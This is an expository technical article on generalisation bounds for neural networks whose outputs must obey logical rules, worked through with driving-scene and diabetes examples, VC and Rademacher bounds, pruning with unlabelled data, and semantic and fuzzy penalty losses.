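# Generalisation bounds for neural networks with logical output constraints

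## Output rules, violation rates and generalisation bounds

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the network fits a sample of examples, but a good fit to the sample does not guarantee good answers on new inputs. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits, with a stated confidence, how much worse the trained network does on new inputs than on the sample.

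Some networks must obey rules that people can specify before training. A model that predicts diabetes should not put a patient's ten-year risk below the five-year risk. A model that reads road scenes should not report one traffic light as red and green at once. An ordinary generalisation bound covers only prediction error. Researchers have extended the theory by using the rules to tighten the bound on error and by bounding how often the network breaks them.

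### A driving network and its rules

A network might receive an image from a car's camera and answer yes or no for four labels: person, pedestrian, pedestrian ahead and brake. Two rules apply to its answers, "pedestrian implies person" and "pedestrian ahead implies brake". A rule "A implies B" forbids only a yes for A together with a no for B. The two rules therefore allow nine of the 16 possible combinations of answers.

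The rule about persons states that one class is a subclass of another. Giunchiglia (2022), in *Deep Learning with Hard Logical Constraints*, starts from such rules before moving to richer ones. The braking rule links what the network detects to what the car does. *Logic and Neural Networks* (Belle, Benedikt and colleagues, 2025), a report on a research seminar, gives nearly the same example: a self-driving car should always stop completely when facing a human.

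But "pedestrian ahead" in the braking rule can mean either the network's own label or an actual pedestrian on the road. A network that fails to detect a pedestrian and drives on satisfies the rule only in the first sense, so it is useful to give the different kinds of rule separate names.

An output rule refers only to the network's outputs, as in "pedestrian implies person". *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, "green and clear implies forward", which forbids one of the eight possible combinations of the three labels. An input–output rule also refers to the input, but only to properties that a program can compute from it. If the driving network also received the car's speed, "speed zero implies not overtaking" would be an input–output rule. A world rule depends on a fact about the scene that the network itself has to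 perceive, such as whether a pedestrian is actually there.

A program can check output rules and input–output rules on any footage without human labels. Checking a world rule requires someone to record whether the pedestrian was there. Unlabelled footage is easier to obtain than labelled footage, so a program can check the first two kinds of rule on larger samples. However, a network can satisfy an output rule while misreading the scene.

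### Risk, violation rate and gap

C(x) is the set of outputs that the rule allows on input x. An output rule allows the same set for every image, which in the example is the nine permitted answers. A world rule also defines such a set, but computing it from the image requires knowing what was on the road.

The violation rate V(f) of a model f is the probability that f gives an output outside C(x) on a new input from the data distribution. If f returns probabilities over outputs instead of a single answer, V(f) is the average probability it puts outside C(x). *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (2025) reports this quantity. On the first of two test scenes, its rule-enforcing model put 0% of its probability on forbidden outputs, while the comparison models put between 20% and 49% there.

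The risk R(f) is the expected prediction error of f on new inputs from the same distribution, for instance the probability that it gets the pedestrian label wrong. We cannot observe V(f) or R(f) directly, but we can measure their counterparts on a finite sample. The observed violation rate V̂(f) is the share of the sample on which the model breaks the rule, and R̂(f) is the average error on the sample. The generalisation gap is R(f) − R̂(f), the expected error on new inputs minus the average error on the training sample.

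The bounds below assume that the training and test data come from the same distribution, so they do not cover a move to different cities. Khan, Teeti and colleagues (2024), in *ROAD-Waymo*, trained a detector on streets in Oxford and found that its detection score fell more than threefold on streets in American cities.

### One fixed model

Suppose an engineer fixes a model f before collecting n scenes, each drawn independently from the distribution. Let Zᵢ be 1 if f breaks the rule on scene i and 0 otherwise. Each Zᵢ has mean V(f), and their average is V̂(f). How far below V(f) can V̂(f) fall by chance?

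Wassily Hoeffding answered this in 1963. Pick any λ > 0. The event V(f) − V̂(f) ≥ ε is the same as the event that exp(λ Σ(V(f) − Zᵢ)) is at least exp(λnε). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. The draws are independent, so the mean of the product is the product of n means, and Hoeffding showed that each of these is at most exp(λ²/8) when the variable ranges over an interval of length 1. Together:

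P( V(f) − V̂(f) ≥ ε ) ≤ exp(−λnε + nλ²/8)

The right side is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). Setting that equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

V(f) ≤ V̂(f) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

With 10,000 scenes and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the added term is 0.012. A model that broke the rule on 3% of the scenes therefore has a true violation rate of at most about 4.2%. Reducing the added term to 0.001 takes about 1.5 million scenes. The same argument bounds R(f), provided the error lies between 0 and 1. The formula does not include the size of the network, so the bound is equally tight for any number of weights.

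### The price of choosing the model

Training breaks the assumption that made this easy, that the network was fixed in advance. The training procedure chose its weights from all possible settings because they did well on this same sample.

Suppose each of a million models breaks the rule on 20% of scenes. The chance that any one model shows no violations on a sample of 50 scenes is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 14 in a million, so we expect about 14 of the models to show none. A procedure that picks the model with the fewest observed violations will most likely return one of these. Its observed violation rate is zero, and Hoeffding's formula, wrongly applied, gives an upper limit of 17% for a model whose true rate is 20%.

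The repair is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The set of all functions that the learner could return is the hypothesis class. If it has N members, the probability that any of them has a true violation rate exceeding its observed rate by ε is at most N·exp(−2nε²). Solving for ε as before, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every f in the class at once,

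V(f) ≤ V̂(f) + √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

For the million models and 50 scenes, the limit is now 41%, which is valid but not very useful. The limit depends on N, the number of candidate models, only through its logarithm, so with 10,000 scenes, having a million candidates instead of one raises the added term from 0.012 to 0.029.

A modest neural network with ten million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has up to 2 to the power 320 million settings. The formula then gives an upper bound on the violation rate of about 10,500% with 10,000 scenes and about 1,050% with a million. Both bounds are true but vacuous, because a violation rate cannot exceed 100% anyway.

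Counting weight settings is wasteful, because many settings give the same answers. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis counted patterns of answers instead. The VC dimension of a class of yes/no functions is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Straight-line boundaries in a plane have VC dimension 3. Lines can split three points (not all on one line) in all eight ways, but they cannot split any four points in all sixteen. A class with VC dimension d produces at most (en/d)ᵈ patterns on n ≥ d inputs, far fewer than the conceivable 2ⁿ once n is much larger than d, and the bound becomes

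V(f) ≤ V̂(f) + √( 2d·ln(en/d) / n ) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

Here d is the VC dimension of the class of violation patterns. Each pattern is a function that indicates, for one f the learner could return, whether f breaks the rule on input x. A bound on prediction error uses the patterns of right and wrong answers instead. With d = 1,000 and a million scenes, the middle term is about 0.13. If d were as large as the number of weights in the ten-million-weight network, the bound would need more than fifty million scenes to drop below 100%.

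The VC dimension describes the worst possible set of inputs. Rademacher complexity describes typical ones. Attach a random sign σᵢ, plus or minus one, to each of n scenes, and measure how well the class can match the signs:

Radₙ = E[ max over f of (1/n) Σ σᵢ·vᶠ(xᵢ) ]

where vᶠ(x) is 1 if f breaks the rule on x and 0 otherwise. (For infinite classes the maximum becomes a supremum.) With probability at least 1 − δ,

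V(f) ≤ V̂(f) + 2·Radₙ + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

If the class has a single member, Radₙ is 0 and the bound reduces to Hoeffding's. If the class can produce every pattern of violations, Radₙ is ½, so the middle term is 1 and the bound is vacuous. If every function in the class obeys the rule, each vᶠ is zero everywhere, so Radₙ is 0 however large the network is.

### Two questions that look like one

Whether a rule improves the bound on prediction error and whether the violation rate itself can be bounded are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse because the same formulas apply to both. A rule may improve the error bound because it excludes some functions from the class, and a smaller class has a smaller complexity term. Answering yes to one question does not answer the other. For example, if the driving network marked every label as absent from every image, its violation rate would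 be exactly zero under both output rules, but it would miss every pedestrian.

A trained model can also violate a rule less often than other models and still predict worse. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning with Requirements*, trained several kinds of model to predict diabetes risk one to ten years ahead, under the rule that risk must rise with time. Neural networks broke the rule for over 99% of patients. Logistic regression and random forests, two older and simpler methods, broke it for about 20%. Random forests had the fewest violations but were also the worst predictors at the five-year mark.

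Infrequent errors on single outputs can also add up to many rule violations. In *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024), a network read handwritten digits with 97.6% accuracy, but when it read all 30 given digits of a Sudoku puzzle, the results obeyed the Sudoku rules only 70.2% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would read all 30 digits correctly about 48% of the time, so a good share of the results that obeyed the rules probably still contained a misread digit.

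### How often real detectors break the rules

The standard evidence that output rules matter in driving is *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022), which provides 243 rules for labelling 22 existing driving videos from Oxford, each about eight minutes long. Human annotators had already drawn a box around each road user and traffic light in the videos and given each box some of 41 labels. Of the 243 rules, 214 forbid a pair of labels, such as red and green on one traffic light. The 41 labels allow about 2.2 trillion combinations, and the rules permit 4,985,868 of them, roughly one in 441,000.

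They then trained six video detectors on the labels alone. A detector gives each label a score between 0 and 1 and outputs the label if the score exceeds a threshold. At the most favourable threshold they tried, 0.1, every detector broke at least one rule in more than 90% of its predictions, and at 0.9 the share reached 99%. The manifesto by Giunchiglia and colleagues a year later gives the lowest share as 89%. All six detectors sometimes reported a light as both red and green. One correctly labelled a traffic light red, then labelled it both red and green in the next frame.

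Some of the violations behind the 90% figure, particularly at high thresholds, may reflect missing labels rather than contradictory ones. One rule requires at least one road user or traffic light in every box, and another requires a location unless the box holds a traffic light. A box for which no label passes the threshold therefore breaks two rules at once, and the typical prediction broke about two. The detectors were also weak, with the best scoring about 31 out of 100 on the usual measure of detection quality. However, better detection did not go with fewer violations, as one of the stronger detectors broke the rules more often than one of the weaker ones.

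In a later measurement, the violation rate depends on whether frames or boxes are counted. *A Mathematical Framework*, which also tested Sudoku, reports that a different detector obeyed all the rules on 27.5% of frames and so broke at least one on 72.5%. A frame fails if any box in it fails, and Khan and colleagues count an average of five road users per frame in the Oxford videos. If boxes failed independently, a violation rate of 23% per box, far below 90%, would be enough to produce that many failed frames. The result also comes from a single run with three test videos. Because frames from the same video resemble each other, the number of independent draws is much closer to three than to the number of frames, and Hoeffding's added term for n = 3 is 0.71. Neither measurement establishes V(f) for a detector in use, and both used designs from 2021 or earlier.

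*Constraint-aware Learning of Probabilistic Sequential Models for Multi-Label Classification* (2025) reports violation rates on 11 datasets outside driving for a plain network, without the rules built in. The network broke the rules more than 10% of the time on four datasets, with a maximum of 20%, and at most 0.1% of the time on the other seven. Neural networks therefore don't always break rules as often as they do on ROAD-R.

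Rule noise is the probability that the correct output breaks the rule. In practice, researchers estimate it from human labels, which contain mistakes. Giunchiglia and colleagues dropped the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at once, because some labels in the Oxford videos violated it. Khan and colleagues kept that rule among the 251 they wrote for American footage and corrected the labels instead. After automatic checks, they repaired 6,276 annotations in a dataset that tracks about 54,000 objects.

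Engineers can impose a rule on a network's output in three main ways. Penalty training minimises prediction error plus a weight ρ times the violation. Constrained training minimises prediction error subject to a stated limit on the violation. A constraint layer maps every raw output to an allowed one as a final step. In the ROAD-R experiments, penalty training somewhat improved most detectors' accuracy but never significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a rule. A correction step applied to the finished output removed every violation.

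## How a rule shrinks the class of models a network can learn

How far a rule tightens the bound on prediction error is easiest to see in a class small enough to count.

### Counting functions

If a model answers yes or no for ten labels, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of answers. If each label is a subclass of the next, so that "pedestrian" implies "person", "person" implies "road user" and so on, only 11 combinations are allowed, because a yes for one label requires a yes for every label above it. The lowest yes can be at any of the ten labels, or every answer can be no.

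Suppose the model is a lookup table that sorts inputs into 100 cells and stores one combination of answers per cell. Let H be the class of all such tables and |H| the number of tables in it. The rule reduces |H| from 1,024¹⁰⁰ to 11¹⁰⁰, and its natural logarithm from 693 to 240.

Suppose some table in the class is right on every input, and training returns a table with no errors on the sample, where an error means that at least one of the ten labels is wrong. A table with risk above ε gets n independent examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−εn). By the union bound, the probability that any such table survives is at most |H|·exp(−εn). Setting this equal to δ gives the number of examples that suffices:

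n = (1/ε)·( ln|H| + ln(1/δ) )

For a risk of at most 5% with 95% confidence, the formula gives about 13,900 examples without the rule and about 4,900 with it.

Most of that saving is in the number of examples the formula requires, not in the number the model needs. Whether a table errs on an example depends only on which of its cells are wrong. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of wrong cells, with logarithm 69, and applying the same argument to these sets gives about 1,450 examples. This figure is the same with and without the rule, because a cell can be right or wrong whether it has 11 options or 1,024. The rule restricts each cell separately, so an example from one cell carries no information about any other, and the model has to see most of the cells with or without the rule.

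### Why large networks gain so little

A rule can only lower the complexity of a class, but the fall may be too small to matter.

Large networks can fit almost any labelling of their training sample. *Deep Networks as Logical Circuits* (Snyder and Vishwanath, 2019) cites a 2017 finding by Zhang and colleagues that networks reach zero training error even on labels unrelated to the inputs. If a network can produce every labelling, it can still produce every allowed one when the chain of implications is enforced, so the number of possible labellings of n inputs falls from 1,024ⁿ to exactly 11ⁿ.

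The complexity term in the VC bound is √(2·ln P / n), where P is the number of patterns. It equals 372% for 1,024ⁿ patterns and 219% for 11ⁿ. Both values exceed 100%, so the bound is vacuous in either case, and more data does not help because n cancels. Counting patterns of right and wrong answers instead gives 2ⁿ patterns and a term of 118%, with or without the rule.

Training may not reach most of these patterns. Snyder and Vishwanath trained networks of several sizes on points in a plane. When a straight line could separate the two classes, the trained network's boundary was almost always nearly straight, whatever the network's size. They put the VC dimension of their nine-layer network, over all weight settings, at about one million, compared with 3 for straight lines. Points in a plane differ greatly from camera images, so we can't infer from this experiment how small the reachable class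 is for a driving network. But it suggests that a useful numerical bound for a real network must depend on something other than the number of patterns the network could produce.

### Hints and the VC dimension

In the early 1990s, Yaser Abu-Mostafa of the California Institute of Technology used the term "hints" for rules that aid learning. *Monotonicity Hints*, by Sill and Abu-Mostafa, defines a hint as any piece of side information about the function to be learned. Its example is monotonicity, which means that the output moves in only one direction as an input rises. The paper applies this hint to credit card applications, among other problems.

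Unlike the chain of implications, a monotonicity hint links different inputs. Suppose the 100 cells are now income bands in rising order, and the model gives one yes/no answer per band. Without a hint there are 2¹⁰⁰ tables, and the VC dimension is 100. If the answer can only switch from no to yes as income rises, 101 tables remain. The VC dimension drops to 1, because no table can answer yes for a lower band and no for a higher one. The sample size given by the formula falls from 1,450 examples to about 150. A finer count doesn't undo this reduction, because a yes for one band means a yes for every higher band.

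In *Hints and the VC Dimension*, Abu-Mostafa (1993) worked out how a hint changes the VC dimension of the class. One such hint is an invariance, the knowledge that a certain change to the input leaves the answer unchanged. He also defined a VC dimension for the hint itself and used it to estimate how many examples a learner needs to "absorb" the hint.

A model needs examples to learn a hint only when the hint is not already built in. The review *Hints* (1995) describes how training can present a hint through virtual examples. For an invariance, a virtual example could pair an input with a changed version of it and require the model to give both the same answer. Virtual examples need no human labels because nobody has to know the correct answer.

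### Pruning the class with unlabelled data

*A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Balcan and Blum, 2009) gives a formula for how many labelled examples such unlabelled checks can replace. The paper assigns every function f and input x a compatibility score between 0 and 1, which measures how well f fits a prior belief on that input. The function's "unlabeled error rate" is 1 minus its average score. If we set the score to 1 when f(x) lies in C(x) and to 0 otherwise, the unlabelled error rate equals the violation rate V(f).

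Balcan and Blum mostly considered other beliefs, such as that a boundary between classes should avoid dense clusters of data. They also considered models that give a single yes/no answer, but their proof for finite classes of models works for any kind of output.

Write H(τ) for the functions in H with a violation rate of at most τ. Suppose that the correct function is in H and never breaks the rule. Then the following numbers of unlabelled and labelled examples suffice:

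n(unlabelled) = (1/ε)·( ln|H| + ln(2/δ) )

n(labelled) = (1/ε)·( ln|H(ε)| + ln(2/δ) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, every function with no errors on the labelled sample and no violations on the unlabelled sample has a risk of at most ε. The proof applies the counting argument twice. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, every function with a violation rate above ε breaks the rule at least once on the unlabelled sample, so the learner discards it. The remaining functions all belong to H(ε), so the labelled sample only has to rule out the inaccurate functions in H(ε).

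For the ten-label lookup table, with all 100 cells equally likely, the formulas give about 13,900 unlabelled and 5,700 labelled examples. The labelled number is higher than the earlier 4,900 mainly because the pruning can keep tables that break the rule in up to five cells. A model with the rule built in needs no unlabelled examples.

Pruning takes more data when the rule is noisy. If the correct output breaks the rule on a share t of inputs, the learner can no longer discard a function for a single violation. It has to estimate violation rates and keep every function whose rate might be close to t. Balcan and Blum show that the size of the labelled sample depends on H(t + 2ε), and that the unlabelled sample grows to (2/ε²)·(ln|H| + ln(4/δ)). With rule noise of 5%, the lookup table needs about 7,000 labelled and 558,000 unlabelled examples.

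The gain also depends on the data. If the inputs form no clusters, the belief that a boundary should avoid clusters excludes nothing. Balcan and Blum contrast this with a graph of examples in two tightly linked groups with few links between them, under the belief that linked examples share a label. Every labelling that respects nearly all the links is then close to one of four: all yes, all no, or one group yes and the other no, either way round. A learner needs few labels to choose among these four.

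Even there, a function can fit the labelled sample perfectly and be consistent with nearly all the links, yet be wrong almost half the time. One example is the function that classifies the labelled positive examples as positive and everything else as negative. Balcan and Blum's better bound therefore covers only learners that first use the unlabelled data to pick a few representative functions, and then use the labels to choose among them.

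For infinite classes, the VC dimension may not reflect any of the gain from a rule. Straight lines that avoid two compact, well-separated clusters can label a large sample from those clusters in only four ways, yet they have the same VC dimension as all straight lines. Balcan and Blum instead count the patterns that the surviving functions produce on typical data. The required size of the unlabelled sample depends on the patterns of rule violations, which can be more complex than the functions themselves. Functions that switch from no to yes at one point on a line have VC dimension 1, but a rule that depends on the switch point in a complicated way can generate many more violation patterns than a VC dimension of 1 allows.

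### Side knowledge in linear models

*Generalization Bounds for Learning with Linear, Polygonal, Quadratic and Conic Side Knowledge* (Tulabandhula and Rudin, 2014) derives bounds for models whose prediction is a weighted sum of p input features. The prediction is βᵀx, where the weight vector β has length at most B and every input vector x has length at most r. The allowed weight vectors therefore fill a ball of radius B.

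The side knowledge concerns particular unlabelled inputs. An expert might know that one patient's risk exceeds another's by at most c. This gives the linear constraint βᵀ(x₁ − x₂) ≤ c, which removes a cap from the ball. Several such constraints leave a shape with many flat sides, which is the polygonal case. Knowing that neighbouring inputs should get similar predictions gives a quadratic constraint, which confines the weights to an ellipsoid. A linear constraint becomes conic if it must hold despite uncertain measurements.

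A single linear constraint does little to tighten an error bound. Without the constraint, (2Br/ε + 1)ᵖ functions are enough to approximate every function in the class to within ε. The constraint cuts off part of a slightly enlarged ball of weights, which multiplies this number by the fraction of the ball that remains. That fraction is always more than half, because all-zero weights satisfy the constraint and so the cut never reaches the centre. Error bounds depend on the logarithm of the number, which therefore falls by less than 0.7. With 100 weights and ε at a tenth of Br, the logarithm is 304 without the constraint.

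Quadratic knowledge can do more, since it can squeeze the ball in many directions at once. Let A be the matrix of an ellipsoid βᵀAβ ≤ 1 that encloses all the allowed weights, and let X have the n training inputs as its columns. Tulabandhula and Rudin prove that

Radₙ ≤ (1/n)·√( trace(XᵀA⁻¹X) )

where Radₙ is the Rademacher complexity on the given inputs. Without side knowledge the standard limit is Br/√n. Suppose the data vary equally along 100 features and the side knowledge forces 90 of the weights almost to zero. The limit then falls to about a third, since √(10/100) is 0.32, which is worth as much as ten times the data. Tulabandhula and Rudin also prove a lower bound of the same form, smaller by a factor of ln n and a further factor that depends on the data. When that further factor is not too small, there is little room to improve the upper bound.

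These results cover linear models, so they would apply to a neural network only if an engineer fixed every layer except the last before drawing the sample. The linear case has some practical support. Tulabandhula and Rudin cite work by Gómez-Chova and colleagues in which quadratic knowledge of this kind raised accuracy by 2 to 3% on satellite and aerial image tasks.

### A saving by a constant factor

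Mey and Loog (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, survey what theory can promise from unlabelled data. They restate Balcan and Blum's result in terms of the VC dimension. To come within ε of the best function that obeys the rule up to a tolerance t, a learner needs a number of labelled examples proportional to

( VC(H(t + 2ε)) + ln(2/δ) ) / ε²

The number of labelled examples an ordinary learner needs is given by the same expression, with VC(H) in place of VC(H(t + 2ε)), so the rule reduces that number by a factor of at most about VC(H) / VC(H(t + 2ε)). This ratio depends on the class and the rule, and more data does not increase it. Halving ε takes about four times as many labelled examples, with or without the rule.

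A constant factor can still be large, or even infinite. In an example that Mey and Loog adapt from work by Niyogi, all inputs lie on a closed curve in the plane, and one half of the curve is labelled yes. If the learner does not know the curve, the class has infinite VC dimension and cannot be learned from any finite number of examples. Once unlabelled data reveal the curve, the learner only has to find the two points where the label switches, and the remaining class has VC dimension 2.

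By contrast, Mey and Loog report a theorem by Golovnev and colleagues about finite sets of inputs on which every labelling is possible. On these sets, a learner that knows the full input distribution needs at least as many labels as an ordinary learner that is allowed twice the error and twice the probability of failure. This is because the labels already seen carry no information about the labels of unseen inputs, which is also why the ten-label rule did not help the lookup table.

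An improvement of more than a constant factor requires stronger assumptions. For instance, if each cluster of inputs contains only one class, labels are needed only to identify each cluster's class, and the excess error can shrink exponentially with the number of labelled examples. An output rule such as "pedestrian implies person" doesn't provide this information about how inputs cluster.

### When outputs depend on each other

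The counts so far treat a set of ten labels as one answer. A model that scores combinations of labels often builds the score from smaller terms, called factors, that each depend on only a few labels. In the chain of ten labels, nine factors could each score one pair of neighbours. A pair has four possible settings, so the model computes 36 scores instead of 1,024.

Cortes and colleagues introduced factor graph complexity in 2016 to take advantage of this. It is a version of Rademacher complexity that attaches a random sign to every setting of every factor on every example, and measures how well the class can match those signs. The resulting bound grows with the number of factors and the number of settings per factor, rather than the number of complete outputs. Each implication in the chain forbids one of a pair's four settings, leaving 27 of the 36 scores. A rule that ties all ten labels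 together and cannot be split into pairs could require a single factor with up to 1,024 settings, which would remove the advantage.

Dependence between outputs also reduces the evidence in a sample, as similarity between frames of one video does. London and colleagues warned in 2016 that such dependence between outputs can hurt generalisation. With 100 independent frames of 50 boxes each, the term Hoeffding's inequality adds to the observed error rate at 95% confidence is 0.017 if errors on different boxes are independent, and 0.12 if all the boxes in a frame are right or wrong together.

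Enforcing a rule can create such dependence. For example, if a model enforces the chain of implications by switching on every label above a detected one, a single false "pedestrian" at the bottom of the hierarchy could make up to nine other labels wrong. The rule reduces the number of possible outputs, but the remaining errors may occur in groups.

### What symmetry has that logic lacks

A symmetry is an invariance under an explicitly defined transformation of the input. For example, the mirror image of a street scene contains a pedestrian exactly when the original does. Fyfe (1992), in *Invariance hints and the VC dimension*, points out that engineers can build a network that is guaranteed to satisfy such an invariance.

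A symmetry, like monotonicity, links inputs to each other. If it pairs up the 100 cells of a yes/no lookup table, only 50 can be set freely, and the number of examples that suffices falls from about 1,450 to about 750. For squared error, we can also prove that the risk falls, not just the bound on it.

Let g be the correct function and T the transformation. Assume that applying T twice restores the input, that g(Tx) = g(x), and that T leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged. Split any model f into a symmetric part s(x) = (f(x) + f(Tx))/2 and a remainder d(x) = (f(x) − f(Tx))/2. Then

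E[(f − g)²] = E[(s − g)²] + E[d²]

The cross term 2·E[d·(s − g)] is zero because swapping x for Tx reverses the sign of d and leaves s − g unchanged. Replacing f by its symmetric part s therefore lowers the risk by exactly E[d²]. This reduction is positive unless f was already symmetric except on inputs of probability zero, and the result holds for any sample size and any network.

The equation relies on an input distribution in which a mirrored street is as likely as the original. Cars in Oxford drive on the left, so this is not true there, and the equation holds only approximately.

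No such calculation exists for a general logical rule. "Pedestrian ahead implies brake" does not pair one image with another, so there is no second image to average with. Averaging two allowed outputs does not work either, because the midpoint between "no, no" and "yes, yes" is not a yes/no answer. Repairing a violation can even add errors. If the road is empty and the network reports a pedestrian ahead but no braking, only the pedestrian label is wrong. Switching the brake label to yes satisfies the rule but makes both labels wrong.

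### The cost of a false rule

Everything so far assumes that the rule is true, or nearly so. In *How Hints Affect Learning*, Abu-Mostafa uses this assumption to distinguish hints from regularisation, the general practice of restricting a model to keep it simple. Regularisation may exclude the correct function, but a hint cannot, because it is a known property of that function. This guarantee no longer holds if the rule is wrong, which sometimes happens in practice.

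A false rule sets a floor under the error. On a share t of inputs, the rule noise, the correct output lies outside C(x). A model whose output lies inside C(x) is wrong on every one of those inputs. It follows that

R(f) ≥ t − V(f)

With rule noise of 2%, a model that never breaks the rule errs on at least 2% of inputs, however much data it sees.

A slightly false rule may still help when the sample is small. In the example with 100 income bands, suppose that the best monotone table errs on 2% of applicants while some unrestricted table makes no errors. The union bound then limits the error to 2% plus a small complexity term for the monotone class, and to a larger complexity term alone for the unrestricted class. The monotone class has the better guarantee up to about 41,000 examples, after which the rule makes the guarantee worse. Mey and Loog describe the same trade-off for compatibility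 in general, where a restriction reduces the variance of training but also biases it away from good solutions if the restriction does not match the problem.

Balcan and Blum show how a learner can limit the harm from a wrong rule. The learner ranks its candidate functions twice, once by how well they obey the rule and once by an ordering that ignores it, and then searches the two lists alternately. If the rule is wrong, the learner needs only slightly more labelled examples than it would have needed without the rule. This works only if functions that break the rule stay on the list, so a network that must never break its rule cannot use this method.

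## Training with a penalty for breaking the rule

Pruning works on a list of functions, but a large neural network can represent too many functions to list. Training instead changes the weights in small steps down the slope of a loss. A yes/no check of the rule has no slope to follow, because a small change in a weight usually doesn't change the answer. Penalty training therefore replaces the check with a smooth measure of how badly the outputs break the rule, which is multiplied by a weight ρ and added to the loss.

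### From a formula to a loss

Suppose that on some image the driving network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.8 and "person" a probability of 0.6. If we draw the two labels independently, the forbidden combination (a pedestrian who is not a person) comes up with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so the rule holds with probability 0.68. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, define the semantic loss as minus the logarithm of this probability, which here is −ln 0.68 = 0.39. For any rule,

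L(x) = −ln Σ P(y₁)·P(y₂)·…·P(yₖ)

where the sum runs over the allowed combinations y in C(x), and P(yᵢ) is the probability that the network gives to the value yᵢ of label i. The loss is zero when all the probability lies on allowed combinations, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

At these values, the loss falls at a rate of 0.8/0.68 = 1.18 as "person" rises and 0.4/0.68 = 0.59 as "pedestrian" falls. A training step therefore moves the two labels towards agreement, pushing "person" twice as hard as "pedestrian". The loss contains no information about which label was wrong, so that has to come from the labelled data.

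Fuzzy logic treats 0.8 and 0.6 as degrees of truth instead of probabilities. "Pedestrian implies person" means the same as "not pedestrian, or person", and these two parts have degrees 0.2 and 0.6. Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2024), in *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, tested three ways of computing the "or":

| Fuzzy logic | "a or b" | Degree of truth | Loss |
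|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | max(a, b) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Łukasiewicz | min(a + b, 1) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Product | a + b − ab | 0.68 | 0.32 |

With the Gödel version, the penalty adjusts only the score for "person", because only the larger part counts. The product version matches the exact probability here only because each label appears once. Writing the rule twice and joining the copies with "and" lowers the product degree from 0.68 to 0.46 without changing the rule's meaning.

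Xu and colleagues prove that the semantic loss is the same for any two formulas with the same meaning. They also tried two fuzzy versions of the rule "exactly one label is true". One was constant and the other varied by less than 0.01, so neither gave the network anything to learn from. There are many other schemes for turning logic into a loss, but *A Generalised Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) cites proofs that none can have every desirable property, such as being smooth and giving "A and B" a higher score whenever A's score rises.

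A network can have a fuzzy loss of zero and still break the rule. For example, ROAD-R has a rule requiring at least one of ten road users and traffic lights in every box. If the detector gives each of the ten a score of 0.1, the Łukasiewicz degree is min(10 × 0.1, 1) = 1 and the loss is zero. But at a threshold of 0.5, the detector outputs none of the ten, which breaks the rule.

The semantic loss has a firmer link to the violation rate. If its average over a sample is L, the model gives forbidden outputs an average probability of at most 1 − exp(−L) on that sample, or 27% for L = 0.31. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a loss such as 0.31 does not show whether a model is good or bad relative to the data.

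Thresholding weakens this link. If the network answers "pedestrian" but not "person" at a threshold of 0.5, the forbidden combination has a probability of at least 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The share of inputs with a forbidden answer can therefore be up to four times the average forbidden probability. For a rule with k labels the factor is 2ᵏ, which is 32,768 for the longest rules in ROAD-R, which have 15 labels. A limit on V(f) for a probabilistic model therefore does little to limit how often the thresholded answers break a rule that long.

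### Why exact probabilities are expensive

The sum in the semantic loss has nine terms for the driving network's two rules and almost five million for the 243 rules of ROAD-R. Training on ROAD-R would require computing the sum for every box at every step. This computation, known as weighted model counting, is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, for which no efficient method is known.

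Xu and colleagues compile the formula into a circuit once, before training. The circuit multiplies probabilities where the formula has "and" and adds them where it has "or". The formula must be arranged so that the sum counts no combination of output values twice. Computing the loss and its gradient then takes time proportional to the size of the circuit. For "exactly one of n labels", compilation reduces the work from about n² steps to about n. For some other formulas, no one knows how to find a small circuit.

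*Learning from logical constraints with lower- and upper-bound arithmetic circuits* (AIhub, 2026) describes how a partial circuit, which covers only some of the allowed combinations, can give a fair estimate of the probability and still train the network in the wrong direction. For the pedestrian rule, the exact probability is (1 − p) + pq, where p is the probability of "pedestrian" and q that of "person". A circuit that covers only the case where both labels are true computes pq, which rises with p, while the exact expression falls with p. Training on this circuit would therefore make the network report more pedestrians. The article's remedy is to build a second circuit from the forbidden combinations found so far, so that the two circuits give lower and upper bounds on the true probability and limit the error in its slope. Its developers tested this method on Bayesian networks, a type of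 probability model, but not yet on neural networks with rules.

Fuzzy losses avoid the counting but can use a lot of memory and slow training. Stoian and colleagues estimate that a standard implementation for a driving detector with 200 rules would need about 100 GiB of graphics memory. They reduced this to under 25 GiB by using the fact that most rules mention only a few labels. On the American driving footage, Khan and colleagues found that the penalty made training about 2.75 times slower.

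### What the penalty weight guarantees

*On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) analyses how a penalty affects both error and violations. It treats each complete output as one class, so the driving network has 16 classes and assigns a probability to each. The risk R(f) is then the average probability assigned to outputs other than the correct one, and V(f) is the average probability assigned to outputs outside C(x).

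Three ideal models matter in the analysis. The model f₀ has the lowest risk in the class, f∞ has the lowest violation rate, and fᵨ minimises R(f) + ρV(f). Let u be a known upper limit on V(f∞). Then

ρV(fᵨ) ≤ R(fᵨ) + ρV(fᵨ) ≤ R(f∞) + ρV(f∞) ≤ 1 + ρu

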